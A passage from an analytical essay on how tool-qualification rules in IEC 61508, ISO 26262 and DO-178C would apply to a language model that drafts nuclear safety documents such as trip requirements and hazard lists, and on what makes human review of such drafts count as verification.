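A requirements tool is harder to classify. If it drops one row of a table when it exports the requirements for a pressure trip, the programmers never see that row, and the code lacks whatever the row required. Under the definition, the tool has contributed indirectly to the executable code, or at least to what is missing from it. But if the tool generates no code, it belongs in T1 according to the examples.

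EL-Sayed sees this as a deficiency in the standard. Developers choose a class by matching the tool to a description, so a modelling tool that generates no code is classed as T1. No one then has to analyse or address its possible failures, even where its errors could affect safety. EL-Sayed wants developers to study how people use the tool at each stage of the work and ask whether it could introduce an error there or fail to detect one. EL-Sayed also criticises the standard for not specifying how the effort for T2 and T3 tools should increase with the safety integrity level.

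### The draft third edition

A new edition of IEC 61508 will address some of these complaints. In the version that EL-Sayed presented in November 2024, developers rate a tool on three scales and use the ratings to determine how much confidence they need in it.

The tool impact class (TIC) describes what a tool's errors could do. TIC3 is for tools that automatically transform or generate something and can introduce errors into a safety function. TIC2 is for tools that look for errors and can miss them. Tools whose errors would have a negligible effect compared with human errors are TIC1 and need no qualification. Unlike T1, which depends on whether a tool generates code, TIC1 depends on the likely effect of the tool's errors.

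The detection level (TD) describes where someone would catch the error. At TD1 the check is on the tool's own input or output, and at TD2 it is on something derived from them. For a code generator, reading the source code it wrote would be TD1, and testing the program compiled from that code would be TD2. If there is neither kind of check, the level is TD3.

The last scale, functional safety impact (FSI), runs from 1 to 4 and appears to follow the safety integrity levels. The table below gives the minimum confidence, from 1 to 4, for each combination:

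| Functional safety impact | TIC2: TD1 | TIC2: TD2 | TIC2: TD3 | TIC3: TD1 | TIC3: TD2 | TIC3: TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | none | 1 | 1 | none | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

At confidence level 1, the strongest recommendations are for a plan of how the team will use the tool and for proper user documentation. At level 4, they extend to the tool's internal design and the testing of its individual modules. A compiler at the highest safety impact needs confidence level 1 if the team thoroughly checks the compiled program itself, and level 4 if nobody checks anything.

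These numbers may have changed since. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft that national committees voted on that spring, still has a table that balances the same four ratings, in an annex developers would have to follow. The draft sets no AI requirements of its own and refers readers to outside guidance. IEC registered the final text for formal approval on 1 June 2026 and voting closed on 13 November, but IEC (2026) still lists the edition as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, classes T1 to T3 apply.

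### Cars combine impact with detection

Part 8 of ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, covers tools. *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains*, by Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch, describes how they apply the 2011 edition. They list every tool and each way people use it, because the result applies to a particular use and not to the tool in general. For each use, they ask whether a failure of the tool could inject a safety-related fault into the product or lead people to miss one. The tool impact is TI1 if it could do neither, and TI2 otherwise.

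For a TI2 use they then write down the ways the tool could fail and look for steps in the existing process that would prevent or catch each failure. The tool error detection rating is TD1 if there is high confidence in those steps, TD2 if there is medium confidence and TD3 if there is little or none. Impact and detection together give the tool confidence level (TCL):

| Tool impact | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
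|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

The name "tool confidence level" (TCL) is a little misleading, because a higher level means the team needs more confidence in the tool, not that it already has it. TCL1 requires no qualification. At TCL2 and TCL3, the team has to qualify the tool, using methods that depend on the level and on how critical the software is.

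Wildmoser and colleagues illustrate the process with a program that compresses finished software files into an archive for release. The program has no influence on what the software is meant to do, but it could corrupt a file that goes into the product. That would inject a fault, so the impact is TI2. The team can unpack the archive and have a second program compare every file with the original, which makes a corrupted file unlikely to get through.

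Nobody knows all the faults in a program in advance, so a method is needed to list its possible failures. Wildmoser and colleagues try two. In the first, they go through the tool's internal steps, such as reading, transforming and writing files, and ask what could go wrong at each. In the second, they look only at the output and consider how words like "too many", "too few" and "wrong" could apply to each part of it, a technique borrowed from hazard analysis. For the archive, this yields failures such as a corrupted file or damaged file properties. They used both methods on the complete set of tools behind a car supplier's product family. Looking at the output took much less work, although knowing the internal weak points helped later with tools that needed qualification.

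Qualification can rest on validating the tool, evaluating how its makers developed it, showing that they followed a safety standard, or pointing to a long record of successful use. The last sounds easiest, but EL-Sayed gives an example of the arithmetic, for safety software in general, that shows how long the record must be. If software fails on average once every T hours, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is

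e^(−t/T)

To claim with 95% confidence that T is at least a million hours, that chance must be no more than 5%, which takes about 3 million hours of use without a failure. For 99% confidence, it takes 4.6 million. A thousand copies running day and night would need about four months to reach 3 million hours. The calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed each failure. That is a weak assumption for development tools, because users report crashes but may not notice a wrong result.

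### Four tools under three standards

With these rules, a compiler, a code generator, a coverage tool and a plain text editor come out as follows:

| Tool | Aviation (DO-178C) | General industry (IEC 61508, 2010) | Cars (ISO 26262) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Usually no qualification, because the team tests the compiled program | T3 | TI2, then TCL1 to TCL3 depending on the tests |
| Code generator | TQL-1 to TQL-4 by software level; no qualification if the team verifies the code | T3 | TI2, then TCL1 to TCL3 depending on the checks |
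| Coverage tool | TQL-5 in ordinary use | T2 | TI2, then TCL3 if nobody would notice a wrong figure |
| Text editor | No qualification | T1 | TCL1 |

The coverage tool adds nothing to the product. But suppose it reports that the tests have run every part of the trip program when they missed the part that handles a dead transmitter. The engineers stop testing, and a programmer's mistake in that part stays in the software. With a correct report, someone would have looked for it. All three standards therefore count the coverage tool as relevant to safety, though the aviation standard and IEC 61508 treat it less strictly than a tool that can insert errors. ISO 26262 puts both kinds of tool in TI2 and distinguishes them only by how likely someone is to catch the error.

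A text editor does not need qualification under any of these standards, but for different reasons. In aviation, it is exempt because the team does not use it to show that an objective has been met. IEC 61508 lists it as an example of a T1 tool. On a strict reading of ISO 26262, an editor could inject a fault by damaging a file while saving it. It is still rated TCL1, because the compiler would reject most damaged text and reviewers and tests would probably catch the rest. If a new kind of editor made changes that looked right and that reviewers tended to overlook, its rating under ISO 26262 would go up, but it might stay in T1 under IEC 61508 for as long as people kept calling it a text editor.

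### What brings a tool in

Under all three standards, a tool comes under scrutiny when it could introduce an error or miss one. In aviation and in cars, it needs qualification only if later steps are unlikely to catch that error. The tool classes in IEC 61508 do not currently account for the chance of detection, but those in the draft third edition do.

Pothon shows how much this narrows the problem by listing the ways a code generator can fail. If it crashes, it produces no code. If it writes invalid code, the compiler rejects it. A mistake in a comment or heading doesn't change how the program behaves. A tool error affects safety only when the output disagrees with the input and every later step misses the disagreement.

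The severity of a possible failure mostly determines how much evidence the team has to produce. A code generator for Level D software, whose failure would have minor effects at worst, still needs qualification at TQL-4 if nobody verifies its code. The same generator needs no qualification for Level A software, whose failure could kill people, if the team verifies the code. Exclusion by consequence instead uses severity to decide where AI may not be used, but does not exclude it from drafting.

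This division of labour has exceptions. In the draft tables for IEC 61508, a tool with the best possible detection needs added confidence at the two higher levels of safety impact but not at the two lower ones. DO-178C requires teams to check a compiler's untraceable instructions only at Level A. Both committees seem to have reasoned that a check good enough for a minor failure may not be enough for a catastrophic one.

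These standards were written for software, and a hazard analysis is not executable code, but the underlying test does not depend on that difference. DO-330 was also intended for use outside aviation. Pothon explains that each industry adopting it must define its own criteria for which tools need qualification and at what level. Some have left those criteria open. Embedded Computing Design's *Beyond TÜV* points out that the standard for medical device software requires developers to verify their tools without saying how, and suggests borrowing the process from ISO 26262 or DO-330.

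### What the compiler does to the first premise

A defender of exclusion by consequence could say that the compiler is a poor comparison. The instructions it writes run in the plant and operate the trip, so in a sense the compiler acts on the reactor through them. A drafting AI's text has no effect until a person acts on it.

That reply does not work for the coverage tool, because nothing it produces goes into the plant either. The tool can do harm only if engineers believe its report and stop testing, yet three industries have decided that this is enough to make it a safety concern. So the first premise is false if it means that only systems in control of something can do harm. If a defender widens it to say that a system does harm only through its outputs and what people do with them, then a drafting AI can do harm too, and the rule has to rest on review.

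The tool standards support the rule on that point. They allow a good check on the output to replace assurance of the tool, even where a failure would be catastrophic. An aircraft maker can use GCC on flight controls without first putting it through 76 objectives. If review caught errors in an AI's drafts as reliably as testing catches errors in compiled code, the logic of DO-178C would allow the AI to be used without qualification at Level A. Pothon writes that the committee behind DO-330 wanted to encourage automation because tools may be more reliable than people at some kinds of analysis. The committee required adequate assurance that a tool is at least as dependable as the manual process it replaces.

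Testing has an advantage over review because engineers test a compiled program against a requirement that the compiler had no part in writing. If the requirement is that the reactor trips when at least two transmitters read high, a test with two high readings exposes a compiler error that prevents the trip. But if a drafting AI has written "all" instead of "at least two" in the requirement, the programmers will implement "all", the testers will write their tests from the same sentence, and every test will pass. To find that error, someone has to compare the requirement with the hazard analysis and design calculations behind it.

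## Where a drafting AI falls in the tool classes

Under IEC 61508, a word processor that an engineer uses to type the requirement for a pressure trip is a T1 tool and needs no qualification. If the engineer instead asks a language model built into the word processor to write the requirement, then edits the result, the program is still a text editor and therefore T1 by the standard's examples. But if the model wrote 2385 psig, the engineer left it in and a programmer copied it into the software, the model has contributed indirectly to the safety-related system's data, which is the criterion for T3, the class that includes compilers.

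### Why a text editor counts as harmless

A plain text editor is exempt because it only stores what a person typed, but a language model supplies its own content. A requirements tool that generates no code is exempt for much the same reason. When the current edition appeared in 2010, such a tool stored, numbered and linked requirements that people had written. A model that writes requirements also generates no code, so it fits the description of an exempt tool, although the reason for the exemption doesn't apply to it.

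There is still a case for following the examples, because "indirectly", read strictly, covers almost every program in an engineering office, including the email software that delivers a calculation. Companies need a criterion they can apply without arguing over each program, and whether a tool generates code is one.

If a drafting AI is classed as a T1 tool, nobody has to deal with its errors. EL-Sayed complains of this gap in the treatment of T1 tools, with safety analysis tools particularly in mind, and takes it as a working hypothesis that their errors affect safety, directly or indirectly. The gap matters little for an ordinary text editor, which may occasionally corrupt a file, but a drafting AI can also drop hazards or alter setpoints, and nobody would have to deal with those errors either.

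### Five tasks for one model

Classifying a drafting AI by task works better than classifying the model as a whole, because the same model can correct a comma or propose a hazard. The standards do not name these tasks, so the table applies their definitions, read strictly, to five tasks a drafting AI might do for the pressure trip.

| Task | A harmful error | IEC 61508 (2010) | Draft third edition | What could catch the error |
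|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting grammar | "At least two" becomes "two" | T3 if the model can change the meaning, otherwise T1 | TIC1 if the author sees every change, otherwise TIC3 | Software that marks each changed word |
| Summarising sources | The summary omits that a transmitter drifts steadily in one direction | T3 | TIC3 | Reading the sources |
| Drafting a hazard list | The list omits a sudden loss of load | T3 | TIC3 | A separate analysis by people who have not seen the draft |
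| Drafting a software requirement | "All" replaces "at least two" | T3 | TIC3 | Comparison with the hazard analysis and design calculations |
| Drafting a test procedure | The pass mark is too lenient, or the step for reopening a valve is missing | T2 | TIC2 for the pass mark, TIC3 for the valve | A trial on a trip with a known fault, and a check of the valves afterwards |

Based on the official examples, everything except the test procedure would probably be T1. Under ISO 26262, the car standard, all five tasks have tool impact TI2, so how much confidence the team needs in the tool depends on the last column.

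Correcting grammar comes closest to what a text editor does, but it can still change a requirement. For example, a model might shorten "trip when at least two transmitters read high" to "trip when two transmitters read high", which is also grammatical. A programmer who took this literally could write "equal to 2", and the reactor would not trip if three transmitters passed the limit at once. Grammar correction is also the easiest task to check, because the author knows what the sentence meant and software can show each altered word.

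Under ISO 26262, using a model to summarise documents can require more assurance than using it to draft requirements. An engineer asks for a summary to avoid reading the sources, so checking it properly takes up most of the time it saved. If nobody checks it, an omission is unlikely to be found, and the model would be classed as TCL3. It could be TCL1 when it drafts a requirement that someone compares line by line with the design calculation.

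*Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) ranks these tasks differently, rating each use of a language model by its autonomy, on a scale modelled on the levels of automated driving, and by the impact of a wrong output. In its examples, documentation support is minimal risk, summaries and checks of requirements for consistency are low risk, and generating requirements or test cases is medium risk. A company could use the impact scale to rate a particular summary higher. But a company that copies the examples would treat a consistency check as low-risk, even though T2 exists to control failures such as a check missing two conflicting setpoints.

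Test procedures fit the classes awkwardly. A procedure that leaves the valve to a transmitter closed disables the trip, but it creates no defect in the software, so a literal reading of the classes puts the drafting tool in T2.

### Errors that are negligible beside human ones

The draft third edition of IEC 61508 classes a tool as TIC1, and exempts it, if its errors have negligible impact compared with human errors. A drafting AI that makes fewer mistakes than engineers might qualify, depending on which human errors its mistakes are compared with.

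Suppose engineers writing unaided leave ten serious errors in 100 requirements documents and a model leaves one. The model makes a tenth as many errors as the old process, and a better model could make that fraction negligible. But once the model writes the drafts, the engineers no longer make most of those ten errors, so the model's one error may be nearly all that is left. Measured against the errors that remain, a model's errors are harder to call negligible the more of the text it writes, however few they are. A spelling checker fits TIC1 under either comparison, because a person still writes the sentences.

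If TIC1 cannot be used, TIC3 fits drafting better than T3, because TIC3 refers to tools that can introduce errors into a safety function and does not mention code. Tests of the finished trip do not count as detection if the testers work from the same wrong requirement. So at the highest safety impact, a company would have to show that people detect errors in the draft itself, or meet confidence level 4, the most demanding. The annex in IEC's 2025 draft has a clause on classifying a tool in the context of its use, which suggests that a company should rate each drafting task separately.

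### Usage levels for AI

An international document already covers AI as a development tool. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It offers an example of a scheme that sorts AI by how people use it:

| Usage level | Where the AI is | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-relevant system | The system function can make automated decisions using AI |
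| A2 | In the safety-relevant system | It cannot; the AI might only run diagnostics |
| B1 | Used only during development | The function developed with AI can make automated decisions |
| B2 | Used only during development | The function cannot make automated decisions |
| C | Outside the safety function | The AI can still affect the function indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function | Segregation and control of the AI's behaviour prevent any effect |

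Class B1 depends on whether the function that engineers are developing can act automatically, as a pressure trip does. A model that drafts the trip's requirement would therefore be at B1 even if an engineer approved every word. It would not qualify for Level D, because that level's example of segregation is a sandbox that keeps the AI from affecting the function at all, and an engineer's approval is meant to let good text through.

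Validas, a German company that sells tool qualification, reads the levels differently. It assigns B1 to AI that influences code or tests entering the product, and B2, which it treats as one level less critical, to AI that assists engineers. On that reading, keeping a person in charge could move a tool from B1 to B2.

For now the choice between B1 and B2 changes little, because TR 5469 has the same entries for both in its table of measures. The technology class matters more. Class I is AI that developers can build and review under existing safety standards. Class II is AI that needs additional methods, which developers can identify. For Class III, no suitable methods were known when the report came out. According to TR 5469, deep-learning models, which include language models, will probably be in Class II or III. If a language model is in Class III, the report gives no method for using it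 at any level from A1 to C, including for drafting.

The report also covers less than its title suggests. It deals with AI in connection with protective systems such as the trip. It has no method for AI that helps engineers design out a hazard or write information for users, so it doesn't cover a model that drafts the warnings in an operating manual.

ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, will have parts for requirements, guidance and examples. According to *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, its scope covers AI that people use to design, develop and verify safety-related functions. TR 5469 mentioned only design and development. The new specification could also have more influence, because the draft of IEC 61508's first part applies to Class II software only in combination with TS 22440, according to the British standards body BSI. The specification is unfinished.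 Comments on a committee draft of the examples closed in April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's page *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*.

### What a company would have to qualify

If a company cannot rely on people to catch a model's errors, it has to qualify the model. The usual kinds of evidence (a history of use, tests, and an evaluation of the maker's development process) are valid only if engineers keep using the version of the tool that was examined.

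For a language model, the fixed configuration must include more than the version number. Otten and colleagues warn that small changes in a prompt's wording can change the output substantially, often in unexpected ways. The tool therefore includes the model, its settings and instructions, the prompt, and the search software that selects the sources, so an engineer who rephrases the prompt has in effect changed the tool's configuration.

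New versions are a problem for conventional tools as well. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that searches software for errors by mathematical methods, calls tool qualification the most significant obstacle it lists. DO-330 would require a document specifying the program's intended behaviour and limits, a verification plan, a process for handling anomalies, and control over which version developers use. Each release that changed the program's capabilities might need qualifying again. A company can avoid some of this requalification by running its own frozen copy of a language model, but it then misses the improvements in later versions.

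### History of use

Language models have been used very widely, and the standards can be lenient about accepting a tool's history of use as evidence. EL-Sayed shows how one product's developers justified their compiler at safety integrity level 2 of 4 by writing that the industry thought highly of it and that they had used it successfully on many projects. Any company could soon write the same about a popular language model.

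A long record of use would mean much less for a language model than for a compiler. Programmers compile similar code again and again, and tests expose many of the compiler's faults. People use a language model for poems, contracts and computer programs, which provides little evidence of how well it drafts trip requirements. Even a long record with safety documents would be weak evidence about omissions, because a draft that misses a hazard counts as a success until an accident or a later review reveals the gap.

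### Validation by test

Tests avoid that weakness if engineers check every draft thoroughly. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, works out how many drafts this takes in the simplest case. If each draft has probability p of containing an error, independently of the others, the chance that k drafts in a row contain none is

(1 − p)^k

To claim with 95% confidence that the probability p of an error in a draft is no more than 1%, engineers need 299 drafts without an error. With that many drafts, the chance of seeing no errors would be at most 5% if p were 1%. A limit of 0.1% requires 2,995 drafts without an error. If the engineers find one error, the 1% limit requires 473 drafts in total.

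At a plant with 400 similar test procedures, engineers who had checked 299 of them in full would have done three quarters of the work, and could claim only that no more than about one procedure in a hundred is wrong. Tan adds that the result holds only for one fixed version of the model and one kind of task, so the engineers have to start again after a material change in either.

Variable output makes a model harder to test than a compiler. A compiler with fixed settings normally gives the same result for the same input, so a test that passes once will normally pass again. Suppose a model drops a row from a table in one run out of 50. The chance that ten runs of the same test all come out right is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, so the tester will probably miss the fault. Turning off the random choice of words makes the output more repeatable, but the draft can still be wrong, and a slightly different prompt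 can still produce a different draft. This variability doesn't affect a reviewer who checks one particular draft, because the text of that draft doesn't change.

The statistical method also requires a recurring task, and some of the most important documents are written only once. A company writing a hazard analysis for a new reactor has no population of similar documents from which to draw 299 examples, and Tan rules out the method in such cases.

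Another question is what counts as an error in a hazard list. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) used a language model to help with STPA, a hazard analysis method that considers how each control action could be unsafe. The analyst asks four questions about each control action and four more about each unsafe action, so a small system with 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe actions and 320 accident scenarios. That volume makes AI drafting attractive. In their process, an engineer dismisses incorrect entries, meaning those that do not fit the system or that the model made up, and adds any others the analysis needs.

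A test that counts the dismissed entries does not detect missing ones, so a model that listed three real hazards and overlooked thirty would get a perfect score. To count omissions, the testers need a complete list, and *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that nobody can verify before a system operates that such a list is complete. Experts also legitimately differ. Siddique writes that five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees (diagrams of how failures combine) for the same system.

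Testing can still expose a bad model and help a company choose between good ones. *SAFARI* (2026), for example, compares several leading models on real hazard analyses from the car industry, including ratings of severity, exposure and controllability. But agreement with engineers' past analyses cannot reveal a hazard that both the engineers and the model missed.

### The maker's development process

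Confidence level 4 in the draft third edition calls for evidence from inside the tool, including how much of its code the module tests covered. A vendor could supply this evidence for the program that runs a language model. TR 5469 notes that the software libraries beneath a neural network can be Class I even when the network is not.

Such evidence would not cover the drafting. What the model writes about a setpoint depends on billions of numbers adjusted in training, and no separate module handles setpoints. Much the same arithmetic produces every word, so a few prompts would run most of the program's main calculation. The tests could therefore reach high code coverage without revealing whether the model confuses "all" with "at least two". An assessor could also examine how the vendor selected training data and evaluated the model, which might justify some confidence. But existing tool standards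 do not specify how much, and the vendor may not share the details.

A company could still conceivably qualify a drafting AI for a narrow use by freezing one model and one prompt for a repetitive task. Tan's hypothetical example is summarising inspection records with set fields and permitted ranges. This would be far narrower than qualifying the general-purpose assistant in an ordinary word processor.

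### Slotosch's toolchain

Slotosch (2025), one of the three engineers behind the automotive method for listing a tool's possible failures, proposes leaving the models largely untrusted and relying on conventional checks for assurance. *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, describes a set of tools for car software in which AI designs the architecture, writes the code and test cases, and carries out reviews. Slotosch would classify every AI tool in the chain under ISO 26262 and check the AI's output with traditional methods, such as static analysis and code coverage measurements, so that only a few human interventions remain.

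Automated checkers are attractive because they are ordinary programs, which engineers know how to qualify. Validas, which Slotosch co-founded, points out that manually checking everything an unqualified tool produces can cost more than qualifying the tool. The company makes its money from qualification, but the point is sound, and automated checks can reduce the cost of checking.

Slotosch describes the concept as primarily theoretical and says there is no practical experience with it. Tan has tried a similar division of labour on a smaller scale, in the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing. A language model wrote the program that defined the part's geometry. The program had to pass 23 fixed checks before it could be used in the analysis, and it passed them all at the first attempt. Because the checks did not depend on trusting the model, nobody had to estimate how often the model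 makes mistakes.

Each check is only as good as the formal rule behind it, and Tan left a person to judge whether the part was adequate as engineering. The same limit applies to safety documents. A program can compare the "two of four" and the 2385 psig in a drafted requirement with an approved table of values, but it cannot determine whether the table omits a trip that the plant needs. Static analysis and coverage would not reveal such an omission either, because they examine code that programmers or models write later.

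### Rules for software, applied to prose

One objection to classifying a drafting AI as a tool is that tool standards are about software, while a hazard analysis is prose that people read and interpret. A programmer who reads that all four transmitters must agree may well ask why, whereas a processor carries out a wrong instruction as written.

The objection is only partly right about the wording. IEC's draft covers any software used to develop a safety-related system, and the aviation rules list requirements among the outputs into which a tool could introduce an error. A programmer who asks questions can be expected to catch more errors, but the harm is no smaller if the programmer fails to ask. Prose also lacks some of the protection that code has, because no compiler rejects an inconsistent hazard analysis and nobody can run the analysis to see whether it works. The tool classes therefore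 fit a drafting AI imperfectly, but the questions behind them still apply.

Siddique raises a more troublesome version of the objection. Tool qualification is meant to find malfunctions. A plausible but incomplete hazard list is not a malfunction by current definitions, but it can do harm by narrowing what the reviewer thinks of. Siddique sees the same flaw in the draft of TS 22440. Its annex on AI-based software tools covers whether people can catch wrong outputs, on the assumption that the AI drafts first and people review afterwards. The remedy would be to qualify the workflow instead of the tool.

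Siddique builds a simple mathematical model to show why the order of work might matter. In the model, an engineer alone finds 85% of the safety issues and an AI alone finds 65%. If the engineer starts from the AI's list, they find only about 9% of the issues the AI missed, for a total of 68%. If the engineer works first and then asks the AI for gaps, the total is 90%. If the AI only formats and fills in templates, the total is 84%.

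These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured them in safety engineering, and the results depend heavily on them. In the formulas, the result also depends on how capable the AI is, although Siddique concludes that only how people use it matters. With an AI that finds 95% of the issues, starting from its list gives 95%, compared with 92% for the engineer who works first. Starting from the list beats the unaided engineer once the AI finds about 84% of the issues (Siddique gives 74%, which appears to be an error). The order of work still changes the result, so the workflow is worth examining, but a company needs some idea of how good its model is before it can choose the order.

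### The junior engineer

Companies have always let junior engineers draft safety documents, such as test procedures, which a senior engineer then corrects and approves. Nobody requires a junior engineer to write 299 faultless procedures first, or classifies the engineer as a T3 tool. If a language model makes fewer mistakes than a junior engineer, it seems odd to ask more of it.

The comparison between a drafting AI and a junior engineer is partly fair. In aviation, a drafting tool needs no qualification if the team independently verifies what it writes, and a good company treats a junior's work in roughly the same way. But companies also seek assurance about the junior engineers themselves. EL-Sayed's list of the sources of systematic faults includes lack of competence and lack of training, and companies respond by recruiting, training and supervising people and by widening their tasks as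 they prove themselves. An employer who took the comparison seriously would test a drafting AI on each kind of document, limit it to the kinds it does well, and test it again when the vendor changes the model.

A junior can also tell the senior engineer which parts of the draft are doubtful. Developers try to get the same from language models. The instructions in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), a project on hazard analysis by AI, require the model to give a confidence rating and evidence for each hazard, flag anything it has inferred, mark every cited standard for checking, and never present its analysis as ready for certification. This helps a reviewer, but the model is rating its own analysis, so it may give a mistake a high confidence rating.

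A junior engineer who misunderstands how transmitters drift affects a few documents at one plant, and a colleague will probably have understood it correctly, but a model could repeat the same error at every plant that uses it. The senior engineer also learns over the years where a particular junior tends to go wrong, and reads those passages more slowly. It is much harder to know which of a model's passages need that care, because they are all equally well written and the model changes with each new version.

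## When a human approval counts as verification

The third premise of the argument for exclusion by consequence is that a qualified person reviews each draft and can reject it. An engineer who traces every number in an AI's draft to its source satisfies that premise, and so does one who skims the draft and signs it. "Review" can mean reading, editing, verifying or approving, and an engineer can do any of these without the others.

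### Four things to do with a draft

Suppose a language model drafts the pressure trip requirement and writes that the reactor shuts down when "all" four transmitters read above 2385 psig, but the design calls for "at least two".

An engineer who reads the draft learns what it means and may notice if it is unclear or contradicts itself, but this sentence is clear and consistent. An engineer who edits it might change "will shut down" to "shall shut down" and delete a repetition. The tracked changes then show that somebody worked on the requirement, but only on its wording. To verify it, the engineer has to compare each number and condition with the hazard analysis and the design calculations, which exposes the wrong word. Lara, Tifft and colleagues define verification similarly in *Design Control*, a booklet for NRC inspectors, as checking that information has been "correctly and consistently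 translated from the source documents".

Approving a document means accepting it and taking responsibility for it. The approver can properly rely on someone else's verification, as when a manager signs because the file shows that another engineer compared the requirement with the calculations. But a manager can also sign because the draft reads well and the deadline is today, and the signature will look the same. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a paper about nuclear safety reviews, Stein (2026) warns that a signature at the end of an AI-generated workflow is not the same as a substantive review.

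As worded, the third premise requires only approval, because an engineer who skims a draft can still reject it. But being able to reject a draft prevents harm only if someone finds a reason to do so.

### What a check must do to replace qualification

A good check on a tool's output can take the place of qualifying the tool. Together, the tool standards and nuclear quality rules suggest that such a check on a safety document needs defined criteria, must cover the errors the tool can make, must be independent, and should leave a record.

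The criteria must come from a source other than the draft. For the pressure trip, they would be the setpoint in the current calculation, the number of transmitters in the design, and the operating modes in the hazard analysis. Sometimes no such source exists, as with the unexplained 10-metre stopping distance in the braking requirement that Ji gave to a language model. A reviewer could use physics to rule out that figure, but would have had nothing to verify a plausible 60 metres against. Ji wants engineers to record where each value came from, the conditions it assumes, and whether it is a target or a verified figure.

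To see whether a check covers the likely errors, a company can use the car industry's method of listing a tool's possible failures and finding the step that would catch each one. The table applies this method to four errors in the trip requirement.

| Error | Reading the draft | Following the draft's citations | Comparing it with the current hazard analysis and calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All" replaces "at least two" | Might catch it | Catches it | Catches it |
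| The setpoint comes from a superseded calculation | Misses it | Misses it, because the draft and its source agree | Catches it |
| The requirement leaves out start-up | Might catch it | Misses it | Catches it |
| The hazard analysis itself lacks a hazard | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

An engineer can follow every citation in a draft and still approve an outdated setpoint. Asking the model to confirm its own draft would not meet the independence condition, even if its answer looked careful.

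Later readers can tell from the record which kind of review took place. *Quality Assurance Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants and Fuel Reprocessing Plants* (Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50) requires nuclear companies to keep the results of reviews. Inspection and test records must also identify the observer, the type of observation, the results, whether they were acceptable and what was done about any deficiency. Of these, a signature and a date supply only the name. A longer record is no better if the reviewer copied it from the AI's explanation. Stein says such copying would preserve the form of review while weakening its function.

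### A hazard list with one hazard missing

Suppose a model drafts this list of events that could raise the pressure in the reactor:

1. The turbine stops, or valves on the steam lines close, so that steam no longer carries heat away.
2. Control rods move out of the core by mistake, so that the core produces more heat.
3. The heaters that regulate the pressure stay on when they should switch off.
4. A pump adds too much water to the reactor's cooling system.

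A reviewer looks up each of the four events on the list in the plant's records and finds that all are credible and correctly described. But the list omits a failure of the feedwater pumps, which send water to the steam generators to remove heat from the reactor's water. If those pumps stop, less heat leaves the reactor and the pressure rises. Since the event is not on the list, nobody calculates how fast the pressure would rise or confirms that a trip at 2385 psig would come soon enough.

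Two fractions describe the quality of this list:

accuracy = correct entries / entries on the list = 4/4 = 100%

completeness = real hazards on the list / all real hazards = 4/5 = 80%

The reviewer can use the draft and the plant's records to work out how many of the four listed hazards are real. To work out what share of all real hazards the draft lists, the reviewer also needs the total number of real hazards, which checking the four entries can't provide.

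To find the missing pumps, the reviewer has to put the draft aside and work out from the plant itself what could raise the pressure. Pressure rises if the core produces more heat, less heat leaves, water enters the system, or the pressure control fails. Under "less heat leaves", the reviewer might write down the turbine, the steam valves and the feedwater pumps, then find only the first two in the draft. This is a second, rougher hazard analysis, and it uses up much of the time the AI saved.

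Human review works better if the reviewer forms an initial assessment before seeing the AI's draft. Stein warns that people may search less broadly once an automated system has framed the issue, and may treat the lack of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong. Stein recommends that a qualified reviewer work in this order for AI conclusions that matter to safety. Because this is expensive, Stein would reserve it for cases where an undetected error would be serious enough to justify the cost.

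Even then, both lists could omit the same event. Hazard lists from similar plants help with familiar hazards but help less with a new kind of reactor.

### Code can be run

A programmer's mistake in the pressure trip is much easier to expose. Each of the four transmitters reads either high or normal, so there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and a tester can try them all. The program should trip in the 11 combinations where at least two transmitters read high, and in no others. A program that waits for all four to read high will trip in only one of those 11, so it fails ten tests. The tester can find the mistake without suspecting the word "all" or reading the program.

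A safety analysis report might say, "In every foreseeable loss of cooling, the trip acts early enough to keep the pressure within the safety limit." Nobody can test this claim by running it. Engineers can calculate the peak pressure for one event, such as a turbine stopping, and the claim may hold for that event. But "every foreseeable" depends on the hazard list, and no calculation will reveal an event that nobody put on it.

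Safety arguments also rest on engineering judgement, for example that two failures are too unlikely to happen together. Lara and colleagues define such a judgement as one based on examples, experience or observation, without rigorous engineering validation. A reviewer can disagree with it but cannot disprove it with a test.

Appendix B gives design reviews, alternative or simplified calculations, and test programmes as examples of ways to check a design. If a company relies on a test instead of the other methods, it must test a prototype under the most adverse design conditions. A company can do this for a valve or a transmitter, but not for the safety argument for a whole reactor, because the test would require causing the reactor's worst accident.

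Some documents are easier to check than others. A setpoint calculation is almost as easy to check as code, because a second engineer can repeat it and compare the results. The more of a document engineers can turn into calculations, tables or tests, the less they depend on a reviewer noticing something odd in the prose.

### Author or checker?

Appendix B dates from 1970 and does not mention AI. Its third criterion, on design control, applies to work that includes accident analyses and acceptance criteria for tests. The people who check a design must be "individuals or groups other than those who performed the original design", though they may work for the same organisation. So when one engineer writes the requirement for a reactor trip, someone else has to check it.

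If a language model writes the requirement and the engineer reviews it, a company could argue that the model performed the design. The engineer's review would then count as the required check by someone else, and the colleague would not need to check it. This interpretation saves the most labour, but a model is neither an individual nor a group, so the design would have no author.

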